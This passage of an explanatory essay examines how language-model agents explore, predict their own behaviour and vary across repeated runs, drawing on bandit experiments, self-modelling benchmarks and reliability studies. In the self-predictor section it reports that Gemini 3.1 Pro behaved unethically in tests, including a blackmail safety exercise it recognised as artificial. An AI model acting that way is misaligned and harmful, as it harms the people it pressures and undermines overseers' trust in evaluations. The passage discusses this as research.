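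The results leave open whether every current model explores badly. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol's final choices averaged 6.36, against 6.09 for the scripted strategy, though the lead is uncertain. But *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that, on every task and at every budget, simple strategies beat the language models it tested. In one task, models searching for the highest point of a hidden landscape often settled early near a local peak and made most of their remaining queries around it.

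### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a random choice. The earlier two-door example adapted a simpler one from *Shaking the foundations*, in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. A sequence model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random.

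Suppose it draws box 1. In the records, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so if the model treats its own draw like the expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | chose box 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had drawn box 2. The paper calls this self-delusion. If the model instead treats the draw as an intervention, written do(*a*), the probability stays at one half.

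With θ for the hidden fact, *a* for the action and *o* for its result, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The only difference is the middle factor, the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. This factor is legitimate evidence about θ when the expert chose the action, but misleading when the model chose it without knowing θ.

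In the box example, opening a box reveals the truth at once, but when payoffs are noisy, the delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. *Shaking the foundations* describes a bandit with five options, in which the best option pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25% of the time. The expert chooses the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model trained on the expert's records happens to choose option 3 first. The probability it assigns to option 3 being the best then changes as follows.

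| Stage | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing option 3 | 60% | 20% |
| If option 3 then pays | 82% | 43% |
| If option 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

Under the faulty method, the model becomes more confident in option 3 even when option 3 pays nothing. Choosing option 3 multiplies its odds against any other option by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while getting no payoff multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double each time the model chooses option 3 and gets no payoff, which makes the model more likely to choose option 3 again.

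The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds with each method. With the faulty method, the model settled on the best option in one run and mostly chose a wrong one in the other two. In one of those two, it chose the same wrong option 19 times, although that option produced a reward only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it found the best option in all three runs. Its behaviour was then a form of Thompson sampling, so the same random draws led to useful exploration.

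The behaviour of some language models resembles the faulty method. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a frequency bias in Google's Gemma 2 models, which tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the context, even if its reward was low. The version with 27 billion parameters did not show this bias but was greedy instead, favouring the best of the few actions it had seen. A general tendency to continue repeated text could also cause frequency bias, so the result doesn't prove that the models took their own choices as evidence.

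### Whether later training removes the fault

*Shaking the foundations* proposes a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows which action was correct. The training program scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action, regardless of which action the model drew. The model learns to predict the expert from the results of its own past actions, without treating those actions as clues to the hidden fact.

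Recorded text generally can't provide this kind of teaching. If the model opens a different box from the one in the record, the record doesn't show what happens next or what the expert would then have done. Developers first train a language model to imitate recorded text, and this training doesn't correct the fault wherever the writers knew something the text doesn't reveal.

Reinforcement learning works against the fault differently, because the model receives real payoffs for its actions and earns less whenever it wrongly trusts an arbitrary choice. On the five-option bandit, updates that weaken this habit would raise its reward. The models that Chen and colleagues trained had low regret, which fits this account. But those models read a summary of each option's average payoff instead of a list of their own past choices, which makes the task easier, and they still tended to stop exploring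 too soon.

Training on a task therefore probably reduces self-delusion on similar tasks. The effect on other tasks is less clear, because reinforcement learning corrects self-delusion only where it lowers reward. A direct test would show a model the same action twice, once as its own random choice and once as the choice of someone who knew the answer, and check whether the model draws different conclusions. The bandit experiments measure payoffs and patterns of choice, which can't distinguish self-delusion from ordinary greediness.

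### What models predict about their own behaviour

A model's own deviations might also lose their value if the model could foresee them, so it matters how well models can predict what they will do. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine types of question. For example, the model has to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, how often some feature would appear in its output, how likely it is to answer correctly, or what its whole output would be. In another type, it has to write an edit that would change its answer. The researchers find the true answer by running the model, usually several times, on prompts about mathematics, programming, safety and social bias.

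Raw accuracy can mislead on such questions. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore subtract the score of a simple predictor that knows the model's overall tendencies but ignores the particular question. A model that does no better than this predictor scores 0. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

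One counterfactual question added a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answer would stay the same. With the statement included, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten.

Opus 4.7 made the following errors.

| Question | Prediction | Behaviour in five samples |
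|---|---|---|
| How likely is your code to call one of several built-in functions, such as one that finds a maximum? | 92% | It called one once |
| Would a request for variables named after loop commands change whether your code uses explicit loops? | No | Explicit loops rose from two samples to all five |
| How likely are you to give the official answer, shown here, to this question about stereotypes? | 60% | It never gave that answer |

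In the two programming cases, Opus 4.7 reasoned from what programmers normally do or what the request strictly required. In another case, it predicted that an instruction to give a number smaller than the correct one had influenced its answer most, although it had ignored that instruction in all five samples. Zeng and colleagues selected these cases to illustrate failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common these kinds of error are.

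Asking a model to think harder about itself may not help. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to find a small change to some data that would alter their own answer. The researchers told them to imagine seeing each changed version afresh and predict their response. The models followed the procedure, but the overall results barely changed, and their predictions about themselves were often wrong.

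Training helps more. Zeng and colleagues generated questions from about 100 datasets, labelled them with each model's actual behaviour, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct self-predictions. Average skill rose in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on problem sets held out of training. Training only on longer conversations with tools was less reliable and made Qwen3-8B worse on the benchmark.

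Such gains may be narrow. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a method that improved self-explanation by 35 percentage points when researchers planted a known hint in the prompt, but by only 2 points on more general questions.

Models may also give better answers without introspecting. When Zeng and colleagues had trained models predict each other's behaviour, Qwen predicted Llama's better than Llama did. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B had an advantage in predicting themselves on one type of question, so the evidence is mixed, but much of the skill seems to come from general knowledge of how language models behave.

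In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the internal activity of three open models and asked them for counterfactual reports about emotion-like states. When the prompt included examples from a different source, the reports shifted towards that source's answers, even though the internal alteration was the same. Konrad recommends checking whether reports stay stable under such changes to the prompt before taking their accuracy as evidence that a model has a self-model.

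### Predicting the odds and predicting the draw

Even a model with perfect skill on this benchmark could not predict a random draw, because it has no access to the sampler's random numbers. The questions concern its usual answer or the rate of some behaviour. If a model knows that it takes the $10 bill in exactly 1% of runs, it predicts itself most accurately by always answering "the $5 bill", which is right 99% of the time but wrong whenever it takes the $10 bill.

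Better self-prediction does weaken unpredictability in three situations:

- At temperature 0, under identical computing conditions, a perfect self-model would know the action in advance.
- If a deviation begins in the model's written reasoning, the model can read that reasoning before it acts and recognize where it is heading.
- As the policy becomes nearly deterministic, the probabilities themselves almost settle the matter. A model that knows it takes the $5 in all but one of 100,000 runs has little uncertainty left about the next one.

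Self-knowledge does not necessarily cause harm in these situations, because it meets only the first condition of the five-and-ten problem, that the agent knows what it will do. The agent must also misjudge the alternative. The errors that Zeng and colleagues found suggest that current models can misjudge how they would behave under changed conditions.

A stronger model that learned to predict a weaker one could exploit the weaker model's tendencies without knowing any single random choice in advance, like the opponent in Garrabrant's version of matching pennies.

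### The argument that language models are self-predictors

*Shaking the foundations* treats it as an error for a model to learn about the world from its own choice. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* instead starts from the view that choosing is itself a kind of prediction. The essay argues that a language model has no underlying reward or utility function and writes whatever continuation makes its picture of the situation most coherent. Training it to work with people also pushes it to model what they expect of it, and therefore to model itself. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions by design, whereas language models, according to the essay, will probably develop this ability through training.

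On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, believing "I will grab that glass of water" leads someone to grab it, which makes the belief true. A goal is an outcome, such as no longer being thirsty, that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions.

The main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes behaved unethically in tests even when it recognized that the situation was artificial. In one case it identified the test as a safety exercise involving blackmail and noted that this fitted the scenario. According to the essay, this suggests that the model was completing the most coherent story, since a model with stable preferences should prefer the same outcome however the situation is framed.

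On this account, "I will take the $5" and "I will take the $10" are both self-fulfilling, so a model that expects either one can act on it and be right. Accurate prediction alone therefore gives the model no reason to prefer the larger bill, an awkward consequence that the essay does not discuss. A random draw could start the model on either course, and a wish for coherence would then favour continuing it.

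One objection is that developers train language models on reward. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that earn high reward, whatever the model previously expected to do, so it can teach a model to take the $10. The essay accepts that later training gives models lasting tendencies, but those tendencies then play much of the role that a preference would play in an ordinary theory of choice. Gemini's behaviour also has other possible explanations. For example, the model might have learned from rewarded exercises to play along with anything that looks like a puzzle.

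The low scores on the self-modelling benchmark are evidence against the claim that current models already predict themselves well. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models act by predicting, because a model can produce its next word even if it cannot answer questions about its habits, much as people can speak fluently without knowing which words they overuse.

The essay acknowledges that it has no full mathematical model and that its definition of a goal excludes ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as a child's hope of winning an Olympic medal. It suggests accounting for such ambitions with lasting biases towards certain beliefs, and proposes logical inductors as a starting point because some of their traders have far more money than others. But a single rich trader kept Garrabrant's agent taking the $5 bill, so a self-predictor built this way would still need some reason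 to take the $10 and find out what it is worth.

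## Whether more capable agents behave more predictably across repeated runs

Researchers who run the same agent on the same task many times often get different results, even from very strong models. This is evidence against the worry that capable agents lose the benefit of randomness, which depends on capability making behaviour nearly deterministic. Still, training does reduce a model's entropy, and an agent that can rewrite itself might delete its exploration step.

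Runs can differ in their final outcome, in the path the agent takes, and in the choice it makes at a single decision. Suppose an agent handles the same refund request ten times. It might pay the refund every time but check the order and the refund policy in a different sequence. Or it might follow the same path every time but pay the right amount in only seven runs because of arithmetic mistakes. In either case, it might never come close to denying the request. An action counterfactual concerns a single decision, so variation in outcomes or paths is only indirect evidence about whether an agent would ever choose the alternative action.

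### Outcomes and paths in 15 models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. The oldest model dates from March 2024 and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 airline requests whose answer keys are known to be correct.

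If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. With five runs, it drops to 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would still average 0.2, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all have the same outcome.

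Rabanser and colleagues compared the paths agents took in different runs by how often each type of action occurred and by the order of the actions. For example, one run might go search, read, search, answer, and another read, search, search, answer. The frequencies are identical, so the first measure gives a similarity of 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four actions, so the second gives 0.5.

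Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and the latest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ because these models can solve a task in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that capability has already made whole runs predictable, though it doesn't cover the stronger models released since May 2026.

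Agents that operate a computer through its screen vary similarly from run to run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3, running on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks but in all ten on only about 36%, so the outcome varied on about 42% of tasks. The paper attributes such variation to chance events during a run, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's own behaviour, so not all of it reflects different choices by the agent.

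### Why better models can have more varied outcomes

A model that always fails is perfectly consistent, so improving it can make its outcomes less predictable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts in May.

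By Rabanser and colleagues' formula, the earlier models that never finished would score 1 for outcome consistency. The two versions of Mythos Preview would score 0.16 and 0.04. A model that finished every time would score 1 again. Outcomes vary most on tasks at the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves as models improve. (Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the second version was better. If the two were equally able, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.)

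An agent can also be very reliable at each step and still succeed in one run and fail in the next. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish three attempts in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six in ten. At 96.3%, it would complete about 18 steps on average, not far from the 22 that AISI observed.

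### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models that fail tend to make the same mistake each time or different ones. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

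The researchers usually drew at least 30 responses to each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared responses to the same question. Responses with more reasoning than the median were more incoherent than those with less, although accuracy was similar.

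As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

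Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error without the model deviating more often. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.05 for each. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25% to 50%, but the variance itself halves.

The share is a poor measure of exploration, as the example of the two bills shows. In this example, taking the $10 counts as 1 and taking the $5 counts as 0, the correct answer is 1, and the error measure is squared error.

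| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $10 in 99% of runs | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| Takes the $10 in 1% of runs | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 1% |

Both agents take their less usual bill once in 100 runs. The measure depends on whether the usual choice is right, so the first agent's errors are almost entirely incoherent and the second's almost entirely consistent. The errors of an agent stuck on the $5 because of a spurious counterfactual would therefore count as bias.

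Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Even if this is true of long, difficult tasks, an agent can still make the same mistake every time it faces a short, easy choice.

### What a 50% time horizon mixes together

METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, measures capability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success. If *t* is the task's length, the curve is

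p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. The other constant, β, sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might have an even chance of completing any two-hour task, or it might always complete half of these tasks and never complete the other half. The fitted curve would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether repeated runs of the same task would have the same outcome.

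METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its overall success rate was 50%, differences between runs of the same task accounted for at most a third of the variance in these results, and differences between tasks accounted for the rest.

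METR normally runs each task six times, so an agent's results on some tasks look more consistent than they would over more runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success would pass all six runs 53% of the time. Results therefore probably vary between runs somewhat more than these thirds suggest.

The distinction also affects METR's 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* notes that "80% success" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of completing an easy task, an 80% chance on an average one and a 30% chance on a hard one, and that all three kinds are equally long and equally common. The agent meets the 80% standard on the average task, but its chance of completing a random one is only 69%.

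### Different answers at temperature zero

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, so that any variation would come from something other than sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much variation can remain at that setting. The researchers gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

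The differences between runs begin with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations a language model uses to generate text give identical results when the server processes the same requests. The varying answers are therefore not explained by parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, though this is a common explanation.

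The number of requests that the server handles together, called the batch size, changes with how many other people are using the service. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the result looks random to a single user.

The fix is to do the additions for each request in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations where the order matters, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. But the deterministic software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for standard software.

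Developers may want this fix for training as well. The program that generates answers and the program that learns from them have small numerical differences, so a model trains on answers from a slightly different policy. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, reward collapsed partway through a run that ignored the mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, though a statistical correction also worked.

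Batch noise is a source of exploration that an agent can't easily predict, because it has no access to the server's load. But it provides very little support. Like policy churn, it mainly affects choices between options with nearly equal scores, because at temperature 0 a rounding error can't directly change any other choice. It can affect a choice with a clear favorite only indirectly, if it changes which of two nearly tied phrases the model writes early on and this changes the model's later reasoning.

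Users can't always control ordinary sampling either. Rabanser and colleagues report that the reasoning models in their study didn't let users set the temperature, so they ran these models with the providers' defaults. Variation across runs of these models may therefore come from both sampling and batch noise. Users of such models can't raise the temperature to get more exploration or lower it to 0 to get repeatable answers.

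### A hard task and an easy choice

The same model at the same temperature can be unpredictable on a hard task and almost deterministic on an easy one. If, at one point in a hard task, a model scores its preferred plan only 0.5 above an alternative, it picks the alternative 38% of the time at temperature 1. If it scores the $10 bill 12 above the $5 bill, then at the same temperature it takes the $5 bill about once in 163,000 choices, and the chance that it does so even once in 1,000 runs is 0.6%.

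This does no harm if the model is right about the bills. But if it wrongly prefers the $5 by the same margin, it will almost never take the $10. Developers could later train the model on the 378 runs with the alternative plan, but those runs contain no evidence about what the $10 bill pays.

Variation is therefore greatest where the model is uncertain, although a spurious counterfactual does the most damage where the model is confident and wrong. Greater capability should make confident errors rarer, but models do not reliably identify the ones that remain. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence after every task. In recent models, average confidence matched average success more closely. But on GAIA, the newer models' ratings were not noticeably better at separating wrong answers from right ones, and some were worse. These ratings cover whole tasks and are not the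 probabilities that determine a model's actions, so they are only a rough guide to its confidence in a single choice.

Direct evidence about easy choices is scarce. In a March post on its statistical methods, METR (2026) observes that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. These failures are common enough to distort the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was steeper without the easy failures.

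METR also tried capping the curve at 99.5%, partly because some research suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. If a model took the less preferred bill that often, it would have about as much support as an agent with a small forced ε. But METR assumed the 99.5% ceiling and did not measure it. An agent can also fail a task without making a different choice, for example by picking the right approach and then making a typing error.

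Existing benchmarks cannot settle how often such deviations occur. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. The number of runs per task is also a limit, because an agent that never deviates in *n* runs could still have a true deviation rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence.

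| Study | Runs per task | Highest deviation rate consistent with seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 5 | 45% |
| METR | 6 | 39% |
| *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* | 10 | 26% |
| Hägele and colleagues | 30 | 9.5% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 | 0.3% |

For a single choice, none of these studies could distinguish an agent that takes the other bill once in 1,000 runs from one that takes it once in a million.

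Efforts to make agents more reliable may reduce these deviations further. Rabanser and colleagues recommend designing agents for consistency as well as capability, since a business needs to know what its agent will do. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answer probabilities from several runs of o4-mini cut variance in proportion to the number of runs but left bias unchanged.

A majority vote has a similar effect on the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. If an agent takes the $5 by mistake in 1% of runs, following the majority of five independent runs reduces the mistake to about one in 100,000 decisions. But if the agent wrongly prefers the $5 and takes the $10 in 1% of runs, the same vote reduces its chance of discovering what taking the $10 pays from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.
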